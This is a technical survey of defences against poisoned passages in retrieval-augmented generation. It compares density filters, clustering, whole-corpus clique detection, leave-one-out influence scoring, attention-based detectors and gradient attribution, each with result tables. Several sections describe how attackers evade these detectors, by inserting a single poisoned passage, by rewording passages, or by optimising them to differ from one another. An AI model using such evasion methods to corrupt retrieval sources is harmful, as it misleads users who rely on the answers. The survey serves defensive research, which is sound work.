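A passage's density is the total number of occurrences of shared words divided by the number of different words in the passage. Words with similar meanings also count as shared if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.6. FilterRAG removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. For example, it removes a poisoned passage with 50 different words and 15 occurrences of shared words, which has a density of 0.30, but keeps a clean passage with 100 different words and 12 such occurrences, which has a density of 0.12.

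Edemacu and colleagues tested the method on the same three datasets as PoisonedRAG, with 100 target questions from each. The results for MS MARCO, with GPT-4 as the generator, show how much depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Poison among the passages kept | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
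| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

The attack success rate here is the share of questions for which the response contains the attacker's answer, and it was 5% even without poison. A threshold of 0.1 removes almost all the poison but also many useful passages, because a short, direct, correct answer repeats the question's words too. Counting similar words as matches also helps. When Edemacu and colleagues required exact matches, the poisoned share of the passages kept on MS MARCO rose from 6.5% to 41.5%. Using a weaker small model, Llama 2 instead of Llama 3, raised it less, to 21.5%.

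ML-FilterRAG replaces the fixed density threshold with a classifier trained on passages labelled as clean or forged. The classifier's inputs are the density, the total number of shared-word occurrences, perplexity and the probability of the small model's answer. GPT-4o wrote new forgeries in the style of the original PoisonedRAG passages, and the researchers kept only those that ranked in the top 15 and produced the attacker's answer.

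With GPT-4o as the generator, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 83% to 93% of questions without a filter. ML-FilterRAG reduced this to between 3% and 9% and raised the share of correct answers to between 80% and 90%. The white-box attack was harder to filter, and on MS MARCO 15.5% of the passages ML-FilterRAG kept were poisoned, compared with 4.5% for the black-box attack.

Both filters are suited to detecting fluent passages that repeat the question and answer, which perplexity alone tends to miss. But the tests were easier than normal use. Edemacu and colleagues retrieved two poisoned and two clean passages for each question and kept two after filtering, so a perfect filter would always leave two clean passages. In normal use, most questions will retrieve no poisoned passages, so a filter's main effect will be to remove clean ones by mistake. Their comparison system with a clean knowledge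 base had no filter, so the effect of these mistakes is unknown.

FilterRAG needs clean and poisoned examples to choose a good threshold, and ML-FilterRAG needs many labelled examples of both to train its classifier. Edemacu and colleagues tested both filters only against PoisonedRAG, the same attack that the classifier's forged training passages imitated. An attacker who states the false answer once in a longer, more varied passage would lower the density that both filters measure.

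## Can poisoned passages be found by comparing passages with one another?

Attackers often insert several passages that make the same false claim about the same question, so that clean passages do not outweigh them. A fluent false passage may look normal on its own, but these passages resemble one another more than clean ones do. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages for MS MARCO and 0.309 among clean ones.

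Poisoned passages closely resemble one another partly because they give the same answer to the same question. In most experiments, one language model also writes them all from the same prompt, so they differ only because of random sampling. A detector can look for this resemblance without checking which claim is true. Because it tests only for repetition, it can miss a false claim that appears once and remove a true one that several passages repeat.

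### A worked example

Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the earlier question about when the Marlow Street Bridge opened. Three are poisoned (P1 to P3) and give the year as 1958, and two are honest (H1 and H2) and give it as 1931. The table gives the cosine similarity of each pair of passages.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
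| P2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| P3 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| H1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.60 |
| H2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1 |

A simple rule splits the passages into two groups of similar texts and removes any group whose passages have an average similarity to one another above 0.85. Here the poisoned group averages 0.94 and the clean group 0.60, so the rule removes all the poisoned passages and no others.

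Now suppose the attacker inserts only P1, and the retriever fills the other places with honest passages on different aspects of the bridge. No pair scores above 0.61, so neither group reaches 0.85 no matter how the rule splits the passages, and P1 stays. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because P1 is no closer to the other passages than they are to one another.

In a third case, P1 is still the only poisoned passage, but H1 and H2 are copies of one news agency report with slightly different headlines. Their similarity is 0.96, so the rule groups them and removes both. If the remaining honest passages do not mention the date, 1958 is the only date left in the generator's input, and the defence has made the attack more likely to succeed.

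### TrustRAG: clustering, then the model's own knowledge

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, a preprint, apply a rule of this kind to the retrieved passages and add a second stage for the poison it leaves behind. The full procedure is:

1. K-means clustering divides the passage embeddings into two groups. It assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
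2. The program looks for a group whose embeddings are unusually close together. It also compares the wording of passages within the group using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It removes a group of uniformly similar texts but keeps one that seems to mix poisoned and clean passages.
3. The generator writes down what it already knows about the question, without using the passages.
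4. The generator compares this text with the remaining passages, puts consistent information together and discards passages that seem irrelevant or malicious.
5. The generator chooses between its own knowledge and the consolidated passages, and answers from the source it considers more reliable.

The word-overlap check in step 2 matters most when there is one poisoned passage. Without it, k-means would still produce two groups, and the program could throw away honest passages because their group was slightly tighter. The check does not protect honest near-duplicates, though, because they share wording as well as meaning.

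Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG with three generators on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. An attack counts as successful when the poison causes the system to give a wrong answer. The table shows results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, clustering only | Attack success, both stages | Correct answers, both stages |
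|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

Clustering works well when there are at least two poisoned passages to compare. Against a single poisoned passage, it leaves half the attacks successful, and with GPT-4o on MS MARCO the success rate was 24% with or without clustering. Zhou and colleagues intend the model's own knowledge to handle that case, and with both stages GPT-4o's rate fell to 8%.

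The last row shows how much the second stage depends on the model's stored knowledge. Even when all five passages are poisoned, the system answers 83% of questions correctly. Llama answered 70% correctly without retrieval, so it already knew most of the answers. Writing down its knowledge before answering may account for some of the 13-point gain over that score. As with Knowledgeable-R1, the protection would be much weaker on subjects the model knows nothing about.

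Zhou and colleagues also tested more varied poison, written with prompts that changed its meaning, logic and style. With Mistral Nemo 12B on Natural Questions, the attack success rate stayed between 1% and 9%. This result covers both stages together, so it's unclear whether clustering still found the varied passages or the model's own knowledge overrode them.

Without an attack, clustering alone changed accuracy by between −6 and +2 percentage points across the three generators and three datasets. With both stages, accuracy never fell below that of the undefended system. The full procedure makes three model calls per question instead of one and roughly doubles the running time.

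### RAGDefender: estimating how many passages are hostile

RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo describe in a peer-reviewed paper, first estimates how many retrieved passages are hostile and then selects which ones to remove, without calling a language model. It makes the estimate one way for questions that a single passage can answer and another way for questions that need several.

For single-passage questions, hierarchical clustering starts with each passage in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until two remain. To judge whether the larger or the smaller group is poisoned, the program finds the five most important words in the retrieved set using TF-IDF, a score that favours words frequent in a passage but uncommon across the set. If more than half the passages contain at least three of those words, the program uses the size of the larger group as $N$, its estimate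 of the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise it uses the size of the smaller group.

To choose which passages to remove, RAGDefender ranks all pairs by similarity and keeps the top $N(N-1)/2$, the number of pairs that $N$ hostile passages would form. Each passage $i$ then receives a score

$$f_i=\sum_{j:\,(i,j)\in\text{top pairs}}\text{sim}(i,j)^2$$

for positive similarities, and the program removes the $N$ passages with the highest scores. In the first bridge example, the groups contain three and two passages. If the three poisoned passages share the important words, $N$ is 3 and the top three pairs are the three poisoned ones. P1 scores $0.95^2+0.93^2\approx1.77$, P2 and P3 score about 1.79 and 1.75, and both honest passages score zero.

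RAGDefender always forms two groups, so $N$ is at least 1 and it removes at least one passage for every single-passage question, even when there is no attack. In the reported tests on clean Natural Questions, accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and did not measurably change with the other generators. Each set contained one correct passage and four loosely related ones, so removing a passage usually did no harm. A knowledge base with several near-identical correct passages would be a harder test, because these would form the most similar pairs.

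For HotpotQA, whose questions need several passages, RAGDefender instead calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others. It counts a passage as hostile if its mean is above the average of all the means and its median is above the median of all the medians. As published, this formula cannot count more than half the passages as hostile, because no more than half of a set of numbers can exceed the set's median. In the bridge example, it counts two of the three poisoned passages, and P3 would stay.

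Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender on the same three datasets as TrustRAG, with Contriever, DPR and ANCE as retrievers and six generators. They varied the ratio of poisoned to clean passages from 1 to 6, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer. At a ratio of 4 on Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut the success rate with Gemini from 89% to 2%. With GPT-4o, the success rate under RAGDefender was 3% for PoisonedRAG, for an attack based on typing errors, and for false text from a language model.

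On MS MARCO, the average success rate across the six generators was 7% at ratios from 1 to 4 and 11% to 12% at a ratio of 6, and it hardly differed between retrievers. This similarity is weaker evidence that the defence transfers between retrievers than it seems, because RAGDefender uses its own embedding model and the threat model assumes that every poisoned passage is retrieved. Changing the retriever therefore changes little that affects detection.

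The choice of clustering method had more effect. At a ratio of 4 on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 6% of the time on average with hierarchical clustering and 16% with k-means. The surrounding system also mattered. When Kim, Lee and Koo added RAGDefender to BlendedRAG, an existing retrieval system, PoisonedRAG's success rate on MS MARCO questions at a ratio of 6 fell only from 87% to 78%.

A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate while removing clean passages. In the Natural Questions test with 20 poisoned passages and five clean ones, RAGDefender caught 94% of the poisoned passages, or about 18.8 per question. It estimated an average of 21.4 poisoned passages and removes as many as it estimates, so it must have removed about 2.6 of the five clean ones as well. Accuracy then depends on whether the one correct passage remains.

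### CleanBase: searching the whole knowledge base

TrustRAG and RAGDefender compare only the passages retrieved for a question. *CleanBase*, a preprint by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares passages across the entire knowledge base before anyone uses it. This adds no delay when a user asks a question, and it can find related poisoned passages even if the retriever would return only some of them.

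CleanBase builds a graph in which each passage is a point. It links two passages if either is among the other's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. It then removes the weaker links, keeping only those with a similarity above

$$\tau=\mu+z\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of similarity over a random half of the links, and $z$ is 2.5. If the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. Finally, CleanBase looks for cliques, which are sets of three or more passages that all have links to one another, and deletes every passage in them.

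At a threshold of 0.85, CleanBase would delete the three poisoned bridge passages. It would keep the two copies of the news report, because two linked passages do not count as a clique. If a third honest copy formed a clique with them, CleanBase would delete all three. For the same reason, it would miss poisoned passages if an attacker inserted only one or two per question.

Each step helps to limit false alarms. When Jin and colleagues skipped the threshold, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the clean passages in Natural Questions. When they skipped the nearest-neighbour step on FiQA, it flagged about 26%, compared with 0.8% for the full method. They also derive an upper bound on the false-positive rate, for a stricter version that links two passages only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours, and leaving out a remainder of order $p^2$, the bound is the sum of three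 parts:

$$\big[1-(1-p)^{45}\big]+9\lambda e^{\lambda}+\binom{M}{10}p^{10}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an unrelated pair exceeds the threshold, $M$ is the number of other passages in the knowledge base, and $\lambda$ is $p$ times the number of poisoned passages. The bound is informative only if $p$ is tiny. If $p$ is 1%, the first part alone is 36%, and the last part is far above 100% for a knowledge base of millions. For Natural Questions with 500 poisoned passages, $p$ must be about one in a million for the bound to be near 1%. The measured rates are therefore more useful than the bound.

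Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks on six knowledge bases. They used a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO as both the main retriever and the detector's embedding model. Among the datasets, FEVER and SciFact are for fact-checking, and ArguAna contains arguments. These are the results for the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Knowledge base | Passages | Clean passages flagged, black-box attack | Miss rate, black-box attack | Miss rate, white-box attack |
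|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.68 million | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 5.23 million | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER | 5.42 million | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

On HotpotQA, removing the flagged passages cut the black-box attack's success rate, as judged by a language model, from 97% to 6%. The white-box attack's success rate fell only from 91% to 73% on Natural Questions. This attack adds optimised tokens to each passage separately, which makes the passages less alike.

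The detector also depends heavily on its embedding model. On Natural Questions, the miss rate for black-box PoisonedRAG rose from 9.6% to 41.6% with the original Contriever and to 92.6% with ANCE. An operator who changes the embedding model needs to retest the detector on passages known to be poisoned.

A false-positive rate of 1.8% means deleting about 48,000 clean passages from Natural Questions, and 4.0% means deleting about 209,000 from HotpotQA. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because other passages contain the same information. They tested up to 500 ordinary questions per dataset, and the share with at least one relevant passage retrieved fell from 66.0% to 65.7% on average. TrustRAG, tested for comparison, lowered it to 55.4%.

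They also wrote questions about clean passages that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. With CleanBase, the share of these passages retrieved fell from 93.8% to 85.0%. This probably understates the harm to the passages CleanBase itself deletes. On Natural Questions, another detector flagged 35.9% of clean passages, so most of the test questions there must have been about passages that CleanBase had kept.

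### When poisoned passages stand out

All three methods work best when an attacker inserts several similar passages, but an attacker can insert fewer. With no defence in place, reducing the number from five to two on FiQA lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29%. CleanBase did not detect the two-passage attack and so gave no protection against it. Later attacks designed to work with one passage would sacrifice even less success to avoid detection.

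Attackers can also make their passages less alike. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword the black-box passages to differ as much as possible while keeping their meaning. CleanBase's average miss rate rose from 5.7% to 20.3%, and on Natural Questions the attack still succeeded 52% of the time. A white-box attacker who optimised passages to match the question but not one another raised the average miss rate to 96.1%. On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 60% of the time without a defence, compared with 90% for the ordinary version, and CleanBase lowered its success rate only to 57%.

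RAGDefender did better in its own tests of this kind. On MS MARCO, at a ratio of 2, the attack success rate was 15% when the attacker made the passages less similar to one another, down from 97% without a defence. It was 8% when the attacker paraphrased the passages. The difference between the two defences may be partly because RAGDefender always removes the most similar passages it can find, while CleanBase acts only if their similarity passes a fixed threshold.

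Legitimate repetition causes the opposite problem, false alarms. News sites republish agency reports, companies keep several versions of a manual, and product pages reuse standard text. Jin and colleagues argue that duplicates make false alarms harmless, but this holds only if some duplicates remain in the knowledge base. CleanBase deletes every member of a clique, so it could remove all the copies of a fact together. The Wikipedia-based knowledge bases used for Natural Questions and HotpotQA probably contain less of this repetition than a company archive.

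Copying also changes how poisoned passages compete with clean ones. Pereira and colleagues compared a single poisoned knowledge base with a poisoned one alongside a clean copy of the same dataset, and with two poisoned copies. They used regression to estimate the effect of each change, controlling for the other settings.

| Change | Attack success rate | Correct answers | Rank of the poisoned passage |
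|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a second knowledge base | −4.4 points | +6.0 points | 1.7 places lower |
| Poisoning the second one too | +6.2 points | −6.6 points | 1.6 places higher |

Together, these estimates imply that the attack success rate is only about 2 points higher with two poisoned copies than with one poisoned knowledge base. The clean copy helps mainly because its passages push the poisoned passages down the ranking. The effects are modest and come from a small set of questions and one method of writing poisoned passages.

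Pereira and colleagues did not test a detector, but a clean copy of the knowledge base could interfere with the methods above because it gives every clean passage an exact duplicate, as in the third case of the bridge example. Removing exact duplicates before clustering would avoid this, but it would also remove the extra clean passages that were lowering the rank of the poisoned ones. A second, independently written source would be more useful because its passages could support the same facts without looking like copies.

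## Can the model's own behaviour reveal that it has been misled?

The detectors described so far have little evidence for flagging a single false passage in ordinary prose, because its wording is normal and no other passage closely resembles it. But the attack fails unless the passage changes the answer, so a detector can measure the passage's effect on the model instead of examining its text. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, argues that a few poisoned passages can control an answer only if they influence the model more than the clean passages do. However, a correct passage can also have a large influence, especially if no other passage contains the answer.

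### Leaving out one passage at a time

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove a passage and see what changes. The second layer of RAGuard-ZKIP, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch, does this without examples of poison or access to the model's weights. Kumar and colleagues describe the procedure for $k$ retrieved passages:

1. The generator answers the question with all $k$ passages.
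2. It answers $k$ more times, each time without one of the passages.
3. A sentence encoder measures the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the first answer and the answer without passage $i$.
4. The program estimates the model's uncertainty $H$ about each answer from the probabilities of its tokens.
5. It scores each passage and drops the one with the highest score.

The score is

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+0.5\,\max(0,\;H_{\text{all}}-H_{-i})$$

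where $H_{\text{all}}$ is the uncertainty with all the passages and $H_{-i}$ the uncertainty without passage $i$. The first part is high if removing the passage changes the answer, and the second if removing it makes the model more certain.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the question is again when the Marlow Street Bridge opened. The poisoned passage P gives 1958, the honest passage H1 gives 1931, and the honest passage H2 doesn't mention the date. With all three passages, the model answers 1958 with an uncertainty of 0.60. The numbers here are invented.

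| Passage left out | Answer | Similarity to first answer | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1931 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35 |
| H1 | 1958 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21 |
| H2 | 1958 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.02 + 0 = 0.02 |

ZKIP drops P, and the system can return 1931, which it has already generated. H1 also scores fairly high, because removing either side of a contradiction can make the model more certain.

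If there is no attack and H1 is the only passage that gives the date, removing H1 changes the answer most, so H1 gets the highest score. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of false positive. How often it happens depends on whether ZKIP drops a passage for every question or only when the score passes a threshold. Their description of the main experiments suggests that it drops one for every question, but their diagram of the method includes a threshold, and they don't give its value.

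They tested ZKIP on Natural Questions with 10% and 30% poison, using the same generator and definition of success as in their retriever experiments. The attack success rate was 0.000 in every test. The counts below are calculated from their published rates. The last column uses the share of all 1,000 questions for which the correct passage was in the top five.

| Retriever training and share of poison | Questions counted | Successes without ZKIP | Successes with ZKIP | Questions that lost the correct passage |
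|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10% | 69 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, 10% | 69 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary, 30% | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, 30% | 190 | 13 | 0 | 44 |

Zero successes in 69 questions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, and zero in 190 with a rate of up to about 2%. Each condition again used one random seed. In the last row, ZKIP stopped 13 attacks but removed the correct passage for 44 questions, so it may have lost more good answers than it saved.

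Always dropping the top-ranked passage might also have done well here, and would take much less computation. By definition, the poisoned passage in a successful attack ranks above the correct one, so this rule could have stopped many of these attacks. Kumar and colleagues do not report a comparison with it.

Kumar and colleagues also have not tested ZKIP against PoisonedRAG, the most common test in this field, although they have released code for doing so. In their own tests, at most one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned. They expect ZKIP to miss poisoned passages that agree with one another, and PoisonedRAG usually supplies five of these, so ZKIP would probably fail the test.

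ZKIP needs $k+1$ calls to the generator, which is six for five passages and 11 for ten. An operator with a local model can run the shortened versions together in roughly the time of two answers, but one who pays a provider per call must pay for all $k+1$. The provider must also return token probabilities, and not all providers do. Testing a random half of the passages would save calls, but Kumar and colleagues have not measured how much protection would be lost.

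### Does poison make a model less certain?

The second part of ZKIP's score rests on the assumption that poison confuses the model, so removing it lowers uncertainty. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *When Context Bites*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA with either clean passages or a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. With poison, the model assigned higher average probabilities to its answer tokens, and ten answers to the same question were more alike, a pattern they call "blind confidence".

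Both accounts can be right, because the experiments compare different things. Ren and colleagues replaced two of five clean passages with PoisonedRAG passages that supported the same false answer. Kumar and colleagues had in mind a single false passage that contradicts honest ones. A model may be uncertain if its passages give 1958 and 1931 once each, but this is less likely if two passages give 1958 and the others don't mention the date.

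PoisonedRAG's passages also state their answer directly, while questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require the model to combine facts from several passages. The extra confidence may therefore come from having a direct answer in the context, and a genuine passage that stated the correct answer as directly might have the same effect.

ZKIP's assumption about uncertainty fits a lone false passage that leaves the model uncertain between two answers, while blind confidence fits several passages that agree or a single one written to sound authoritative. The first part of ZKIP's score can still catch a false claim that the model accepts confidently, if the claim comes from only one passage. Suppose the model's uncertainty with all three passages is only 0.20 because P is persuasive. Without P, uncertainty rises to 0.50, so the second part of P's score is zero. Without H1, it falls to 0.05, which gives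 H1 a score of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.085. P still has the highest score, 0.20, because removing it changes the answer.

That margin depends on the sentence encoder. If the encoder gives "1958" and "1931" a similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.80, P's score falls to 0.05 and ZKIP drops H1, the only passage with the right date. Kumar and colleagues warn that two dates a year apart may look too similar for the method to work.

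Their uncertainty estimate may also depend more on the length of an answer than on the model's confidence. They describe converting the answer's token probabilities to "normalized pseudo-probabilities" and calculating the entropy of those. If this means scaling the probabilities to add up to one, an answer of four equally likely tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ whether each token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.30, while an answer of eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8\approx2.08$.

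Kumar and colleagues planned an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, to compare the two parts of the score. They have written the code but not finished the runs, and their other evidence is indirect. They trained classifiers to recognise poisoned passages from eight measurements of each, including the changes in the answer and its uncertainty. The better classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81, but it correctly identified only 58% of clean passages, and three of the eight measurements require knowing the correct answer. In a simpler classifier, the change in uncertainty contributed less than retrieval rank, similarity to the question or the change in the answer, but this ranking is weak evidence because that classifier's AUROC was only 0.57.

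### Attention that concentrates on one passage

Because confidence does not give poison away, Ren and colleagues base their detector, D-SCAN, on attention instead. As a language model writes each token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much each one contributes. For passage $j$, with $L_j$ tokens, D-SCAN adds the weights that the answer's tokens give to the passage and divides by its length:

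$$a_j=\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t\in\text{answer}}\;\sum_{i\in\text{passage }j}\alpha_{t,i}$$

It then converts these values to shares $w_j$ that add up to one and calculates their entropy, $-\sum_j w_j\ln w_j$. If five passages each have a share of 0.20, the entropy is 1.61, the maximum for five passages. If one has 0.70 and the others have 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 1.01. Ren and colleagues found that poison lowers this entropy because the model concentrates on the poisoned passages, an effect they call attention collapse.

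D-SCAN is a linear classifier that combines this entropy with other measures of how attention spreads across passages and individual tokens. Training it requires labelled clean and poisoned examples, and using it requires access to the generator's attention weights. The tests covered three sets of multi-step questions, with two of the five passages poisoned in half of the cases. These are the AUROC scores:

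| Detector | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| Asking Qwen2.5 7B, with no training | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |

With one answer per question, as in ordinary use, D-SCAN scores only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than asking a 7-billion-parameter model whether the passages contain poison. But asking does not work reliably. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same model scored between 0.63 and 0.73, and Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than chance.

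D-SCAN also detected poison when the attack failed to change the answer, although it did better when the attack succeeded. This is an advantage over ZKIP, which has little to measure if the answer stays the same.

Multi-step questions probably suit D-SCAN, because answering them from clean passages requires the model to draw on several. When a single clean passage answers the question, attention should concentrate on it even without an attack. If all five passages are poisoned and equally persuasive, attention may again spread evenly. Ren and colleagues' experiments did not cover either case.

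The Attention-Variance Filter, from *Through the Stealth Lens*, uses a similar signal but does not train a classifier. It gives each passage a normalised attention score and removes the passage with the highest score. It repeats this until the variance of the remaining scores falls below a threshold or it has removed a maximum share of the passages, with both limits chosen by the operator. For a closed model such as GPT-4, a separate open model can process the passages and supply the attention scores, but this works only if the same passages attract attention in both models. The filter raised accuracy by up to about 20% over other defences.

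### Classifiers trained on a model's activations

*RevPRAG* describes a detector that records the generator's activations in every layer at the last input token, just before the model answers. A convolutional network learns to place activations from correct answers close together and those from poisoned answers far from them. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the most similar of about 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

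The researchers used 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, half with clean text and half with poisoned text. They trained the detector on 70% of the examples and tested it on 20%. Across five generators with up to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones.

The number of poisoned passages made little difference to detection. When one of the five passages retrieved from HotpotQA was poisoned, the detector still caught at least 97.0% of poisoned answers for each of the three generators tested, with a false-positive rate of at most 4.9%. Unlike a clustering method, it does not need several similar passages to compare. It takes about two milliseconds per answer, but it needs full access to the generator. It flags only the answer, so the operator still has to find the passage responsible.

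These rates cover a narrower problem than an operator faces. *RevPRAG* counted a poisoned example only if the model gave the attacker's answer, and a clean one only if the model answered correctly. In practice, a model also makes mistakes with clean passages and resists some attacks. *RevPRAG* is peer-reviewed, but its method scored much lower in Ren and colleagues' tests, which included failed attacks. Catching 97% of poison with 2% false positives implies an AUROC of at least 0.95, while Ren and colleagues measured 0.71 to 0.75. They also used different questions and a different mixture of passages, so the gap could have several causes.

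Operators who cannot inspect the generator may still be able to inspect a reranker. The peer-reviewed paper *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a defence based on the activations of a cross-encoder reranker.

CEG-RAG trains a classifier on these activations using multi-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items. Each group is the set of passages retrieved for a question, labelled by whether it contains poison. By comparing many sets, the classifier can learn which passages are likely to be poisoned. This suits operators who know that an answer was wrong but not which passage caused the error. CEG-RAG then replaces suspicious passages with others, so the generator receives the same amount of text.

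Moradi and colleagues report that, on the same three datasets, CEG-RAG detected over 85% of poisoned sets and over 88.4% of poisoned passages, with what they call a very low false-positive rate. It reduced the attack success rate by an average of 88.74%.

CEG-RAG does not measure whether a passage misled the generator, because the reranker never writes an answer. The reranker's activations mostly reflect how a passage relates to the question, so the argument from relevance applies here too. The classifier may therefore depend on the wording of the attack passages it was trained on, and a new attack could use different wording.

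### The same influential word in several passages

TRACE, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, tries to identify the answer that an attacker has planted. It needs no training data, but it uses the generator's gradients, so it requires access to the model's weights. For five retrieved passages, the standard settings work as follows:

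1. TRACE processes each passage and measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will continue with "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the five most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question.
2. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in at least four passages.
3. It repeats the measurement with each of these phrases in place of "Yes, the answer is:". If the same word from the phrase is among the three most influential tokens in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

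The influence of token $i$, with embedding $x_i$, is the length of a gradient:

$$I_i=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $x$ is the passage and $y$ is the phrase whose probability TRACE measures. TRACE uses the gradient to find the words that affect what the model writes, while GMTP uses a similar gradient to find the words that make a passage rank highly.

Averaged over three generators and three datasets, TRACE raised an alarm on 88.1% of questions with five PoisonedRAG passages and 13.2% of questions with clean ones. On 81.0% of the attacked questions, it also identified at least part of the planted answer. An operator could use that text to search the knowledge base for other poisoned passages.

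TRACE misses most attacks when only some of the passages are poisoned. With three poisoned passages out of five, the alarm rate fell to 23.0%. With one, it was 10.0%, below the false-positive rate, so an alarm was not evidence of poisoning. Chen and colleagues also tried requiring a match in only two passages at each stage. This raised the alarm rate with one poisoned passage to 68.4%, but TRACE identified the planted answer only 7.6% of the time. Words that clean passages happened to share probably triggered most of those alarms.

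TRACE can also raise false alarms when clean passages agree with one another. In 17 retrieved sets where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate was 39.2%. Retrieving more passages creates more chance matches, and with the standard settings the rate rose to 58.3% for ten passages and 84.8% for 20. Chen and colleagues recommend using TRACE as a first check and verifying its alarms with a slower method. If 1% of questions are under attack, TRACE's standard settings would produce about 15 false alarms for every real one.

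### One false passage or several

ZKIP works best when exactly one passage is responsible for the false answer, while clustering and TRACE need several poisoned passages. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes another clustering defence and reports that poisoned passages stand out more as their number grows. In 896 of 900 test cases, the poisoned passages were closer to one another than to the clean ones.

| Retrieved passages | ZKIP | Clustering |
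|---|---|---|
| One false passage, contradicted by an honest one | Likely to remove the false one | Likely to miss it |
| Several similar false passages | Likely to miss them | Likely to remove them |
| Two false passages that agree but use different words | Likely to miss them | May miss them |
| No attack, one honest passage contains the answer | May remove it | Likely to keep it |
| No attack, several near-copies of an honest passage | Likely to keep most of them | May remove them all |

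ZKIP can make matters worse when several poisoned passages agree. Suppose two poisoned passages, P1 and P2, both give the answer as 1958, and the only unpoisoned passage, H1, gives 1931. The model answers 1958 whichever passage is removed, so the first part of every score is near zero. Removing H1 ends the disagreement and makes the model more certain, so H1 gets the highest score and ZKIP drops it.

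Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the procedure after each removal, so that removing one poisoned passage reveals the effect of the next. Removing three passages out of five this way would take up to 13 generator calls. Repeating the procedure also does not solve the problem in the example, where the genuine passage is removed first. Leaving out pairs of passages as well as single ones would reveal the combined effect of P1 and P2, but would take 16 calls for five passages.

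Clustering first and then applying ZKIP makes more sense. In the earlier bridge example, RAGDefender's rule for multi-step questions removed two of the three poisoned passages. ZKIP would then have to find one poisoned passage among the three that remained, which would take four calls instead of six. In the opposite order, ZKIP could remove an unpoisoned passage before clustering began.

The combination would still have trouble with two false passages that agree but use different words. Rewording helped poison get past CleanBase, but RAGDefender still stopped most paraphrased attacks, so the seriousness of this problem depends on the clustering method. If every retrieved passage is poisoned, neither method can produce the right answer without fetching other passages.

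Using both defences would also increase false positives. If clustering wrongly removes a needed passage on 5% of ordinary questions and ZKIP does so on 10%, and their errors are independent, together they would do so on 14.5%.

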